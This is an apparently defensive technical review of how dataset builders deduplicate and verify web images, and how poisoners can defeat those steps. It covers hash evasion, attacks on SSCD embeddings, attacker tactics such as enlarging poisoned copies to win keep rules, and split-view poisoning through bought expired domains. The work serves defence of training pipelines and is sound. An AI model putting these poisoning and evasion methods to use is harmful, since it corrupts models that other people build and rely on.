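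Measurements of SSCD show a similar contrast. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) reports that SSCD's similarity scores were fairly stable under mild noise but fell under blur and speckle. They also fell noticeably when the researchers flipped or partly covered a picture, so Aubin and colleagues' finding that SSCD can handle flips may not always hold. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) tested changes aimed at SSCD itself. It used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a picture and its edited copy score higher than a picture and an unrelated one; chance would give 0.5. SSCD's AUC was 0.986 on unaltered pairs. After changes of at most 4 grey levels, half of Shadowcast's cap, it was 0.057, so unrelated pairs nearly always scored higher than true copies.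 DINOv2, a general-purpose image embedding, held up noticeably better, but the researchers broke every model they tried.

A poisoner usually targets a different encoder from the one that computes the fingerprint, so the effect on the fingerprint is hard to predict, but there are reasons to expect it to move somewhat. Poisons that Xu and colleagues computed with other vision-language models also worked on LLaVA-1.5, so perturbations can transfer between models. Krakover and colleagues found that they can also transfer to CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one shared space. They altered pictures to fool four image classifiers other than CLIP, and CLIP's embeddings shifted in a consistent direction. A simple detector based on that shift distinguished altered pictures from clean ones with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.94 for the five attack methods that capped the perturbation at 8/255.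 The AUC was about 0.67 for two other methods, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

Those results don't show what would happen with SSCD. CLIP is not a copy-detection embedding, and many of the pictures came from Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are only 64 pixels wide. A detector can also pick up a shift far too small to prevent a match. At *MONET*'s threshold of 0.75, two vectors can be up to 41 degrees apart and still count as the same picture.

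SSCD also has a different training goal. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) introduced SSCD and describes an ideal embedding as one that keeps different pictures apart even when they show the same kind of thing. A perturbation that moves a photo of Biden towards "Trump" in a vision encoder's features therefore need not move it far in SSCD's.

Most images poisoned to target a different encoder probably still match their originals under SSCD. This is less certain than a match under pHash, so a builder who relies on it should test it.

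### Deliberate evasion

Published studies mostly find that attacks aimed at the fingerprint succeed. Jain and colleagues tried to evade pHash, aHash, dHash and PDQ, using 1,000 pictures in each of ten runs. More than 99.9% of the attempts succeeded, and the altered pictures still showed the same content. The thresholds were 6, 10 and 14 bits for pHash and ranged from 70 to 90 bits for PDQ. PDQ's developers suggest 30 bits, a much stricter threshold that should be even easier to evade. In *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust to adversarial detection avoidance attacks*, Wong, Jain and colleagues (2022) also evaded the model that won Facebook's 2021 copy-detection competition with all 100 pictures they tried.

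In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) disagree, arguing that earlier studies gave the attacker too much freedom. They limited both the visible distortion and the number of hashes the attacker could request, and counted an evasion as successful if at least 30% of the bits changed. By that standard, the best attack succeeded on 1% of pictures for PDQ, 28% for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA.

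They also measured smaller changes in the hash and the effects of ordinary edits. The table gives the share of pictures whose hash changed by at least the stated amount. The evasion rows show the best result of any attack on 100 pictures, and the other rows use 1,000 pictures.

| Hash | Cause of the change | At least 10% of bits | At least 20% | At least 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | JPEG compression | 0% | 0% | 0% |
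| PDQ | Resizing | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| PDQ | Deliberate evasion | 64% | 10% | 1% |
| NeuralHash | JPEG compression | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | Resizing | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | Deliberate evasion | 99% | 77% | 28% |
| PhotoDNA | JPEG compression | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| PhotoDNA | Resizing | 99% | 55% | 0% |
| PhotoDNA | Deliberate evasion | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The 30% column is not the relevant one for a dataset builder, because PDQ's suggested threshold of 30 bits is about 12% of the hash. The relevant success rate lies somewhere between 64% and 10%. The limit on requests is also less realistic here than for a closed commercial service, because PDQ and pHash are public and only computing time limits how many hashes an attacker can compute. Madden and colleagues compared PhotoDNA hashes bit by bit rather than number by number, so the PhotoDNA figures probably exaggerate how far those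 hashes moved.

Evading a hash while also poisoning a model is harder than what either of these studies tested. At the loosest thresholds, Jain and colleagues evaded pHash on 83.5% of pictures and PDQ on 73.4% with a root-mean-square change of up to about 25 grey levels. A poisoner who stays within 8 levels can change a picture less than a third as much, and the same change must also shift the vision encoder's features. The calculation for pHash suggests that 8 levels could be enough to evade it at a strict threshold, and the SSCD result shows that 4 can be enough against an embedding, but neither accounts for poisoning the model as well. Researchers have also proposed hardened hashes, such as the one in *CertPHash*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues.

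Loosening the threshold to catch perturbed images also makes unrelated pictures match. Jain and colleagues estimate that thresholds large enough to make their attack harder would probably flag more than a billion pictures a day if messaging services used them. In deduplication, a looser threshold would discard unrelated pictures.

### What a match or a missing match tells a dataset builder

A match means that two pictures have the same coarse structure, or similar embeddings. It is almost no evidence of poisoning, because harmless and poisoned copies match their originals at nearly the same rate. If 1 in 1,000 copies of known pictures is poisoned, and 99% of harmless copies and 98% of poisoned ones match their originals, then about 1 in 1,010 matching copies is poisoned, almost the same proportion as before the check.

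The exact distance doesn't help much either, because heavy JPEG compression and noise-like poison shift pHash's cells by similar amounts. A distance of 2 bits could easily come from one or the other.

With the same invented rates, about 1 in 500 of the copies that fail to match is poisoned. If every poisoner evaded the hash, the figure would rise to about 1 in 11, and the other ten would still be harmless copies that somebody had cropped, rotated or heavily filtered. A builder can't calculate these rates without knowing which pictures are copies, and in a new dataset most pictures without a match are new.

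A poisoned image may also have no public original to match. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, the attacker used a generative model to make a new picture from a text description and then perturbed it. A perceptual hash could still link such pictures to one another if several looked alike.

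## Removing near-duplicates from a training set

Large collections of web images contain many duplicates. *VL-Dedup* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that LAION-2B, a list of about two billion captioned web images, includes some 700 million duplicates. Deduplication reduces their number. When a dataset contains both a poisoned image and its clean original, the rule for choosing which copy to keep usually determines which one the model trains on.

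### The procedure in order

Builders usually run the cheapest comparison first, so that the expensive ones have fewer pictures to process:

1. Remove records with the same web address or the same file bytes.
2. Compute a perceptual hash of each remaining picture and match pictures whose hashes are equal or close.
3. Compute a copy-detection embedding of each picture, look up its nearest neighbours, and match those above a similarity threshold.
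4. Join the matching pairs into groups.
5. Apply the keep rule to each group.

Aubin and colleagues followed roughly this order for *MONET*, starting from 2.9 billion image–text pairs. They first filtered the two largest sources for resolution and visual appeal, which left about 91 million images. Matching by web address and pHash within each source then removed about 19.7 million. The paper's main text gives this number for both methods together, but its appendix gives it for pHash alone, so pHash's share is uncertain. After merging the sources and removing unsafe images, they ran pHash again to find copies across sources, and then ran SSCD.

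| Step in *MONET* | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and pHash, within each source | 19.7 million | 121.1 million |
| Safety filters | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| pHash, across sources | 1.94 million | 116.7 million |
| SSCD, similarity of 0.75 or more | 5.22 million | 111.5 million |

The first two methods removed about four times as many images as SSCD. Building the dataset took about 175,000 hours of graphics-card time, and deduplication accounted for 2–3% of that.

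Equal hashes are easy to find because sorting puts them next to each other, but similar embeddings are harder to find. The 116.7 million pictures that reached SSCD form nearly 7 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. Aubin and colleagues used FAISS, a vector search library, to retrieve the 64 nearest neighbours of each picture, which left about 7.5 billion candidate pairs. They chose 64 because it covered the largest group of near-duplicates they had found.

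SSCD's developers recommend the threshold of 0.75 for 90% precision on their benchmark, meaning that about one in ten declared matches there was wrong.

The program first puts each picture in its own group, then merges the groups of every matching pair. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C do not match. Aubin and colleagues then kept the highest-resolution picture from each group and used the aesthetic score to break ties.

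The order of the filters can also matter. In *MONET*, the watermark filter ran after deduplication. If a group contains a large watermarked copy and a smaller unwatermarked one, the keep rule selects the large copy, the watermark filter then removes it, and the dataset ends up with neither. A poison detector that runs after deduplication has the same problem, because the clean copy may already be gone when the detector rejects the poisoned one. The builder can avoid this by running such filters first, or by storing a list of each group's members and bringing back another copy when one is rejected.

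### Where the matches go wrong

In *MONET*, pHash falsely matched images whose hashes differed by only 1 bit. Aubin and colleagues show three kinds of false match: horizontal stripe patterns, small objects on a uniform background (a bee, a bird, a coffee mug), and products centred on white (a shoe, a memory card).

The stripes show why a strict threshold doesn't prevent this. In an ideal picture of horizontal stripes, brightness changes only from top to bottom, so the 56 of a pHash's 64 coefficients that measure left-to-right variation are all zero. The median is therefore zero, and only the other 8 bits can be 1. One of those represents overall brightness and is always 1, which leaves 7 bits that can differ. All such pictures share at most 128 hashes, so a dataset with thousands of them will have many exact collisions. The tied coefficients also make odd distances, such as 1, possible.

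SSCD has trouble distinguishing images that share a layout but contain different text. Two bar charts made from one template, with different titles and unrelated data, had an SSCD similarity of 0.92, far above the threshold. Their pHashes differed by 20 bits, so pHash correctly identified them as different. Two pictures of a quotation beside the same portrait, with different words, had an SSCD similarity of 0.91 and a pHash distance of 4, so both methods wrongly identified them as copies. Removing such pictures is harmful because a model needs examples with different text to learn to write text in images.

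For heavily edited copies, however, pHash is a poor substitute for SSCD. Liu and colleagues cropped test pictures by 35%, rotated them by 6 degrees, shifted their colours, added a text watermark and mirrored half of them. An off-the-shelf deduplicator based on pHash missed 4,975 of the 8,701 pairs that it should have matched. An SSCD threshold reached an F1 score of 0.998. (F1 combines precision with recall, the share of true matches found, and 1 is perfect.)

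### How other builders choose their thresholds

In *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) started with 43.7 million illustrations, ornaments and other picture regions cut from scanned Harvard Library books. To compare methods for detecting near-duplicates, they built a test set of 376 pictures containing 70 near-duplicate groups and chose the threshold with the best F1 for each method.

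| Fingerprint | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, 64 bits | 14 bits | 0.77 | 0.44 | 289 |
| pHash, 256 bits | 82 bits | 0.81 | 0.65 | 278 |
| CLIP | 0.96 similarity | 0.75 | 0.58 | 104 |
| SSCD | 0.83 similarity | 0.93 | 0.82 | 123 |

For the full collection, the team used a 144-bit pHash with a threshold of 16 bits, and SSCD with a threshold of 0.86. pHash alone would have removed 22.2% of the pictures and SSCD alone 31.0%. The team removed a picture only where both methods agreed, which cut the dataset by 19.6%. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first two are shares of all 43.7 million regions, while 19.6% corresponds to the drop from 28.1 million to 22.6 million after the team had discarded doubtful detections.

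Requiring pHash and SSCD to agree before removing an image protects pictures like the two bar charts, but it loses most of SSCD's advantage on cropped or mirrored copies, because any copy that pHash misses stays in the dataset. Mendez and colleagues note that they could have saved time by running the faster method first and the slower one only on the duplicates it found.

The hash search can also miss near-duplicates that fall within the threshold. Comparing 43.7 million hashes pair by pair would take nearly a quadrillion comparisons, so the program cuts each hash into six 24-bit pieces and compares only hashes that share at least one whole piece. On average, 2.6 hashes share each possible value of a piece. Two hashes that differ in up to 5 bits always share a piece, because five changes can't affect all six. At 16 bits, if the changes fall at random, only about a quarter of pairs share a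 piece, so the search misses most pairs at the edge of the threshold unless a third copy links them. It also skips any value that too many hashes share, so it may miss some of the most heavily repeated pictures.

In *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025) built SEA-VL, a dataset of pictures of Southeast Asian culture. They asked people to judge 50 of the top matches from each near-duplicate detection method. Precision was 2% for pHash. Among general-purpose image embeddings, it was 33% for CLIP, 49% for Nomic Embed Vision and 59% for SigLIP. The more precise methods were mostly slower, with pHash processing about 49 pictures a second and SigLIP about 4.

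Precision depends heavily on how many duplicates a dataset contains, so pHash's precision of 2% can be consistent with its 77% on the book illustrations. The book test set deliberately included many duplicates. If a sample contains only a few true copies, most of any method's top 50 matches must be wrong. Neither figure therefore predicts how pHash would perform on another dataset.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose Nomic Embed Vision as a compromise between speed and precision, and used it to reduce 1.72 million pictures to 1.27 million. If half of its matches were wrong there too, this step discarded many distinct pictures. Its precision was probably higher, because the pictures came from LAION and COYO, and such web collections contain many copies.

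For Apertus 1.5, an open language model that also accepts images and audio, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, set the rule by type of picture. They applied it to images that enter training without any text:

- For most sources, only images with identical 64-bit hashes counted as duplicates.
- For satellite images, they computed the hash from a smaller version of the picture, to catch repeated tiles of forest, water and cloud.
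- For video filmed from the wearer's point of view, they allowed a small Hamming distance, to remove neighbouring frames.
- For documents and web pages, they eventually turned hashing off. Different pages with one layout can have the same hash, and early checks showed that the step was removing valid examples for text recognition.

Turning hashing off for documents protects useful data, but then this step would not group a poisoned page with its original.

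The next table compares these thresholds with others already mentioned. The last column estimates how many unrelated pictures would match each picture in a dataset of 100 million if every hash bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Who used or suggested the threshold | Threshold | Share of the bits | Chance matches per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, for most Apertus sources | 0 of 64 | 0% | Practically none |
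| Liu and colleagues, to find candidates for a second check | 2 of 64 | 3% | Practically none |
| Jain and colleagues, strictest setting attacked | 6 of 64 | 9% | 0.0005 |
| Jain and colleagues, middle setting | 10 of 64 | 16% | 1 |
| Mendez and colleagues, best on the small test set | 14 of 64 | 22% | About 350 |
| pHash's own documentation | 22 of 64 | 34% | About 840,000 |
| Mendez and colleagues, on the full collection | 16 of 144 | 11% | Practically none |
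| PDQ's developers | 30 of 256 | 12% | Practically none |

The 14-bit threshold had a precision of 0.77 among 376 pictures but would be useless among 100 million, so a threshold tuned on a small sample can fail badly on the full dataset. The estimates are also too optimistic because they assume that hash bits are as random as coin tosses. In real pictures, stripes and white backgrounds produce false matches even in the rows marked "practically none".

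### Groups that grow too large

The program merges two groups whenever a member of one matches a member of the other, so a single false match can join otherwise unrelated groups. The two largest groups that Mendez and colleagues found with SSCD contained 824,599 decorative items and 418,436 barcodes. The search retrieved at most 30 neighbours for each picture, so groups of that size can only have formed through long chains of matches. Keeping only one picture from the larger group would discard hundreds of thousands of decorative items, many presumably distinct.

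Liu and colleagues measured the effect of chaining on 50,000 captioned pictures. One of their matching programs, which used both captions and images, accepted no false matches among 9,494 labelled test pairs. But joining all the pairs it accepted, labelled or not, put 7.7 million pairs of unrelated records in shared groups, and one group contained 33,362 records. Checking only the labelled pairs would have missed this problem. Matching the same records by SSCD alone caused little false grouping, so captions probably contributed many of the false links. The barcodes and ornaments show that matching by image alone can also form giant groups.

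Their remedy is to limit group size. The program accepts the most confident matches first and skips any merge that would create a group larger than five records. This cut the false pairs from 7.7 million to 385. But the right limit depends on the data. When they added groups with 10, 20 and 40 true copies, a limit of five split those groups and F1 fell to 0.30. Web collections can contain far more than 40 copies of a popular picture, so a low limit would leave many duplicates in place.

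### One picture with several captions or questions

Most of these procedures compare only images, but a training record for a vision-language model also contains text. A model can learn different things from two records that pair the same image with different text, and removing one of them as a duplicate discards its text.

Liu and colleagues checked how much caption information is lost when only one record is kept from each group of near-duplicates. They took 50 groups in which nearly all the records had correct matches, kept the record whose caption best fitted the picture, and deleted the other 187. Two AI models judged whether each deleted caption contained a fact missing from the one that was kept. Both models found a lost fact in 70 of the deletions, and at least one did in 141. In one group, they kept "A cat sleeping on a bed with a small TV in a bedroom" and deleted a caption mentioning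 that the cat had long hair and the bed was white.

Their own method uses a vision-language model to identify captions that add information, keeps those, and sets doubtful records aside for a person to review. It deleted only 28 records from the same groups and lost a fact in 5 to 15 of them. Deleting 28 at random would have lost a fact in about 10 to 21, so the improvement came partly from better selection and partly from deleting fewer records.

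Removing repeated images does more harm in visual instruction datasets, which teach a model to answer questions about pictures. VQAv2, COCO-QA and RefCOCO all use pictures from COCO, a public photo collection, but pair them with different questions. Someone who combined these datasets and removed repeated images would keep only one question per photo.

Practice seems to vary. *Xuanwu* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-moderation model whose training data includes all three of those datasets. Its pipeline removes repeated web addresses, then compares texts by shared word sequences and images by pHash. In one run, it removed duplicates within a set of about 530,000 new samples, then compared the new samples with 150,000 existing training samples and with the test sets, to keep test images out of training. The description doesn't specify whether one photo with five questions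 counts as one sample or five. The Apertus team avoided the question at this stage by hashing only images without text.

For instruction data, a builder can group matching images, store one copy, and keep every distinct question attached to it. Records then count as duplicates only if both the image and the text match. This keeps useful questions, but it also lets an attacker keep several records with the same poisoned image by varying the text.

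### What happens to poisoned images

The three copies of the Biden photo from the opening example share a pHash, so they form one group. If they are the same size, *MONET*'s rule uses the aesthetic score to choose which one to keep. A change of at most 8 grey levels could move that score slightly in either direction, so the poisoned copy might well be the one kept.

An attacker who knows the rule can make the poisoned picture more likely to be kept by saving it at a higher resolution than the original. The model's vision encoder shrinks every picture to its input size, so much of the perturbation should survive the enlargement, though an attacker would need to check this. Attackers may have to enlarge their pictures anyway, because a poison made at 336 × 336 pixels, the input size of LLaVA-1.5's encoder, would fall below *MONET*'s minimum of 512 × 512.

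The following table covers the main cases. It assumes that every poisoned image matches its original and that variants of one original match one another, which is likely under pHash but not certain. "Keep first" means keeping the record that comes first in the dataset.

| Case | Keep first | Keep best resolution | Keep one at random | Delete all | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poisoned image, original absent | Poison stays | Poison stays | Poison stays | Poison stays | Reasoning |
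| One poisoned image, original present once | Poison stays if listed first | Poison stays if larger | Poison stays half the time | Both go | Reasoning |
| 50 poisons from 50 different originals, all absent | 50 stay | 50 stay | 50 stay | 50 stay | Reasoning |
| 50 poisons from 50 different originals, all present | Those listed before their originals stay | Up to 50 stay | About 25 stay | All go, with 50 clean pictures | Reasoning |
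| 50 different poisoned variants of one original | At most 1 stays | At most 1 stays | At most 1 stays | All go | Reasoning |
| One poisoned file repeated 50 times, matched by SHA-256 | 1 stays | 1 stays | 1 stays | All go | Reasoning for training; measured effect in a retrieval database |
| One poisoned image with 5 captions, matched by image only | 1 record stays | 1 record stays | 1 record stays | All go | Reasoning |
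| One poisoned image with 5 captions, matched by image and text | 5 records stay | 5 records stay | 5 records stay | 5 records stay | Reasoning |

The first and third rows favour the attacker under every rule and are also the easiest to arrange. An attacker can start from private photos, video frames or generated pictures, none of which have a public original for the poisoned version to match. Deduplication then slightly increases the poison's share, because it removes clean copies and no poisoned ones. In *MONET*, the matching steps removed about 27 million of about 141 million pictures, which would raise the share of unmatched poisons by nearly a quarter, though fifty poisons would still be a tiny share of the total.

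When the training set also contains the originals of the poisoned images, keeping one image at random from each near-duplicate pair removes about half the poisoned ones. Shadowcast succeeded less often with 30 poisoned images than with 50, so cutting 50 to about 25 would probably weaken the attack noticeably without stopping it. The attacker could compensate by preparing twice as many poisoned images.

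Clean copies of a popular picture help offset a poisoned one, but deduplication leaves only one copy. If a photo appears 99 times in clean form and once in poisoned form, a model trained without deduplication trains on the clean version 99 times as often. If the builder keeps one copy at random, the poisoned version has a 1% chance of being kept. If the builder keeps the largest file and the attacker has enlarged the poisoned one, the model trains only on the poisoned version. A random choice is therefore safer here than a rule that an outsider can predict and satisfy.

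Deduplication helps most against attacks that rely on repeated images. The only measurement supporting the table is the SHA-256 test in *Poisoned-MRAG*, which used a retrieval database rather than a training set. Removing repeated files markedly weakened the attack that relied on them and had no effect on the clean-label attack. In a retrieval database, several copies of one picture can presumably displace other evidence from a search result, whereas in training each copy is another example to learn from. Removing copies should reduce their influence in both settings, but the size of the reduction may differ.

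A perceptual hash could group separately perturbed variants of one picture, which SHA-256 could not. How many variants stay depends on how the builder forms the groups. A limit of five records per group would split 50 matching variants into at least ten groups, so at least ten poisons would stay. An attacker can also crop, mirror or recolour the variants enough to escape pHash, which is one reason to run SSCD as well.

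A cruder attack is to copy a clean photo without changing a pixel, attach a false caption and submit it as a new record. If the builder compares only images, they will group the copy with the original and may keep the false caption and delete the true one. Keeping the record whose caption best fits the picture would usually prevent this. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CLIPScore, a standard measure of that fit, detected captions taken from other pictures with an F1 of 0.88. Adding a vision-language model's judgement of each record raised the F1 to 0.94.

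The same rule might also favour the clean copy over a Shadowcast poison. That attack moves the picture's features towards Trump while the caption still names Biden, so a score based on a similar encoder should be lower for the poisoned copy. This is only a plausible guess, and an attacker could design the perturbation to keep the score high. Even so, the score is a better basis than resolution for choosing which copy to keep.

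Keeping the first record can also work well if the records are ordered by trust. A builder who lists a museum's or news agency's own files before anonymous web copies will keep the trusted version whenever there is one. If the order comes from file names or download times, an attacker may be able to influence it.

Deleting every image in a group of near-duplicates is the only rule that removes every poisoned image with a match. In *Institutional Books*, 5.6% of the groups on which both methods agreed had more than one member, so this rule would have removed about one in eighteen distinct pictures from that collection. The lost pictures would mainly be famous photographs, artworks and logos, which people copy most. Anyone could also remove a picture from the dataset by adding a copy of it.

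## Checking that a downloaded image is still the original

An integrity check compares each downloaded picture with a record made when the dataset's maintainer catalogued it, whereas deduplication compares the pictures in a dataset with one another. Many large image datasets need this check because they contain only web addresses and captions, so every user must download the pictures from sites the maintainer doesn't control. A check that requires an exact match discards many harmless pictures, but a perceptual check, which tolerates small changes, usually accepts a subtly poisoned one.

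In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons for publishing datasets as lists of image URLs. The images listed in LAION-5B, for example, would fill several hundred terabytes. A user who downloads the images three years after a list's release gets the original captions but whatever images the sites serve by then.

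In the resulting attack, split-view poisoning, someone takes control of a listed address after the maintainer has catalogued it and serves a different picture there, so users download an image the maintainer never saw. The attacker can't change the captions or add addresses, but can see in the published list which addresses to take over.

### Buying expired domains

The owner of a domain name pays for it by the year, and if they stop paying, anyone can register it. Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and found that 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M were on expired domains. They ranked the domains for sale by images per dollar. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of the dataset, or about 200,000 images, for $1,000, and at least 0.01%, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

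Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones had them too. On the day Kakao Brain released COYO-700M, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, and some domains had expired during that time.

An attacker also needs people who are still downloading the list. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests for twelve months. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors, they counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for listed pictures. By that measure, at least 10 users a month downloaded LAION-400M, and at least 29 a month downloaded Conceptual Captions, a 2018 list of 3.3 million captioned pictures. The researchers served no pictures, only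 a "not found" error.

### A test with 1,000 replaced pictures

To measure the effect on a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. They chose ten object labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose pictures were on cheap expired domains. They then replaced all 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated one.

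The trained model gave the unrelated picture the attacker's label for six of the ten targets. In a second test, the researchers placed ten harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. The image generator Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP's features, then flagged nine of them.

A thousand replaced pictures per target is about 0.00025% of LAION-400M, far less than the 1.4% in Shadowcast's fine-tuning runs. Because training CLIP is expensive, the researchers ran all twenty attacks at once, so the dataset contained up to 20,000 replaced pictures, or about 0.005%. The success rates are also rough because each test had only ten targets.

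The attack relied on repeating each target picture 1,000 times under different captions. Deduplicating by image alone after the download would have removed 999 copies of each picture, but deduplicating by image and text together would have kept them all.

### The cost of an exact check

In an exact check, the maintainer computes the SHA-256 value of each image file while cataloguing it and publishes the value next to the file's address. The download program recomputes the value from the bytes it receives and discards the file if the two values differ. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 value, so the check catches every later substitution.

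It also discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions files from a 2018 download and fetched the same URLs again in 2023.

| State in 2023 | Pictures | Share of the 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but the file had changed | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online, with the same SHA-256 value | 1.1 million | 33% |

An exact check would therefore discard about 62% of the pictures still online. Websites re-encode, resize and crop their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Five years is a long interval, and a newer list would presumably lose fewer pictures. The losses are probably also uneven, because a site that re-encodes its pictures tends to re-encode all of them, so the dataset loses the whole site.

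### What a perceptual check keeps

A perceptual check instead stores a hash such as pHash and accepts a download if its hash is within a threshold distance of the stored one. This would keep some of the 1.8 million changed images, but it is unclear how many, because the researchers didn't report how many still showed the original picture.

An integrity check can use a looser threshold than deduplication because it compares each picture with a single stored hash instead of with all the other pictures. On the coin-toss estimate from the previous section, a threshold of 14 bits out of 64 is useless for deduplicating 100 million pictures, but in an integrity check it gives an unrelated picture only about a 3.5-in-a-million chance of passing. Even if all 2.9 million Conceptual Captions addresses served unrelated pictures, only about ten would pass. Real pictures share some structure, so the true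 number would be higher, but the threshold can still be loose enough to accept slightly cropped copies, whose pHash changes by about 11 bits on average.

COYO-700M is the main example of a list with perceptual hashes. Carlini and colleagues describe such hashes as a way to accept harmless changes to the images, but note that they don't withstand deliberate attack. Kakao Brain's *Dataset Card for COYO-700M* gives a pHash for each image, but mentions pHash only as a way to remove duplicates. Users can still check downloads against the published values once they find out which program computed them. The card's example, c9b6a7d8469c1959, has 32 ones among its 64 bits. That fits a program that compares coefficients with their median, though comparing them with their average could also give 32 by chance.

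### Three kinds of substitution

An attacker who controls an address can serve an unrelated picture, a perturbed copy of the catalogued picture, or an unrelated picture altered to match the catalogued picture's fingerprint. The table also includes three other cases for comparison.

| What the user downloads | SHA-256 check | pHash check |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | Accepts | Accepts |
| A re-compressed or resized copy | Rejects | Accepts |
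| An unrelated picture | Rejects | Rejects, apart from rare chance matches |
| A perturbed copy of the catalogued picture | Rejects | Usually accepts |
| An unrelated picture built to match | Rejects | Accepts |
| A picture that was already poisoned when catalogued | Accepts | Accepts |

Carlini and colleagues used an unrelated picture in their test. A pHash check would have stopped that attack almost completely, because the same picture would have had to match 1,000 different stored hashes.

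**A perturbed copy** suits split-view poisoning well because a clean-label attack works without editing the captions, which the attacker can't do. To repeat the Shadowcast attack, an attacker would look for an address whose photo shows Joe Biden and whose caption names him, then serve the same photo with its features moved towards Donald Trump's. The attacker can get the original photo from an earlier download of the dataset. The pHash would probably stay the same even if the attacker made no effort to preserve it.

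**Making an unrelated picture match** takes more work, because the attacker has to alter each picture until its hash equals the stored one. The attacker doesn't need the original if its pHash is published, since that value is the 64 bits to match. Publishing a SHA-256 value doesn't help an attacker make a matching picture.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that a perceptual check "would not meaningfully prevent" their attacks, because an attacker could adapt the pictures to it. That is probably right for a determined attacker, but they trained a model only on pictures unrelated to the originals and didn't test adapted ones. Shadowcast's perturbed copies worked on a model whose vision encoder stayed fixed. CLIP training changes the encoder, so a perturbation calculated for one encoder may have less effect there. A perceptual check is therefore worth running if the alternative is no check at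 all, but it is a poor substitute for SHA-256 where an attack is a serious concern. It stops the only version of the attack that Carlini and colleagues showed to work, and it also catches the advertisements and placeholder images that appear at old addresses.

A builder can also compute both hashes and sort the downloads into three groups. Pictures that pass the SHA-256 check have not been swapped since their hashes were recorded. Pictures that fail both checks have probably been replaced by something else, and the builder can discard them. Pictures that pass only the perceptual check include harmless re-encoded copies and any perturbed images, so the builder can leave this group out of sensitive training runs or limit further checks to it.

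### The search for past attacks

These domains had been available for anyone to buy for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used them to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

Researchers examined every domain in Conceptual Captions with more than 10 images. Comparing the images by appearance revealed one suspicious domain, which a speculator had bought and set to return an advertisement for every request. Comparing exact hashes flagged two more, but both still had their original owners. Their registrations had lapsed, and the sites had re-encoded their images.

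The search in LAION-400M was less precise because nobody had kept the original files. The researchers had only CLIP embeddings from the time of release, so they counted a picture as modified if the similarity between its old and new embeddings fell below 0.99. By this measure, 183 million pictures, about 45% of the dataset, had been modified by August 2022. These pictures were on 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most modified pictures, and found nothing malicious.

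The count was already 175 million in April. Its small rise over the next four months suggests that many of the differences had a cause other than gradual changes to websites, perhaps how different download programs resized the pictures. With so many false alarms, the researchers could inspect only a small fraction of the domains.

This is fairly good evidence that no crude attacks on these two datasets took place up to about 2022, but weaker evidence that no careful ones did. A perturbed copy might pass a comparison by appearance, and an attacker who needs few pictures could use domains with 10 or fewer. The search also didn't cover attackers who break into a website without buying its domain. Exact hashes would have detected any of these changes in Conceptual Captions, but they would also have flagged 1.8 million other changed files.

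### Which datasets and tools use hashes

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six of the datasets have since added hashes of the image files. The table shows a selection. Its entries come from Carlini and colleagues' paper, except for LAION's description of its own hashes.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Published fingerprint of each picture |
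|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | Cryptographic hash |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | Cryptographic hash |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | None |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | SHA-256, added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | Added after the warning: SHA-256 in the paper, MD5 and SHA-1 in LAION's account |
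| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | pHash |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | None |

A column labelled "hash" doesn't always contain a hash of the image. In the original release of LAION-5B, LAION joined its tables using a hash of the URL and caption, which stays the same even if the URL later serves a different image.

The hashes that LAION added later have a different limitation. According to LAION (2024), it computed MD5 hashes of the images in early 2023, in response to the poisoning study, but the list draws on web data collected up to September 2022. If LAION computed the hashes from fresh downloads, any image replaced between collection and hashing would count as the original.

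Researchers have known for two decades how to create two files with the same MD5 value. This doesn't help an attacker who takes over a web address, because the new file would have to match an existing value, and there is no practical method for that. It could help someone who supplied the original picture and prepared a poisoned one with the same MD5 value at the same time.

Publishing hashes has no effect unless the download program checks the images against them. For PubFig and FaceScrub, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. One script for each dataset could verify the hashes, and only the FaceScrub script did so by default.

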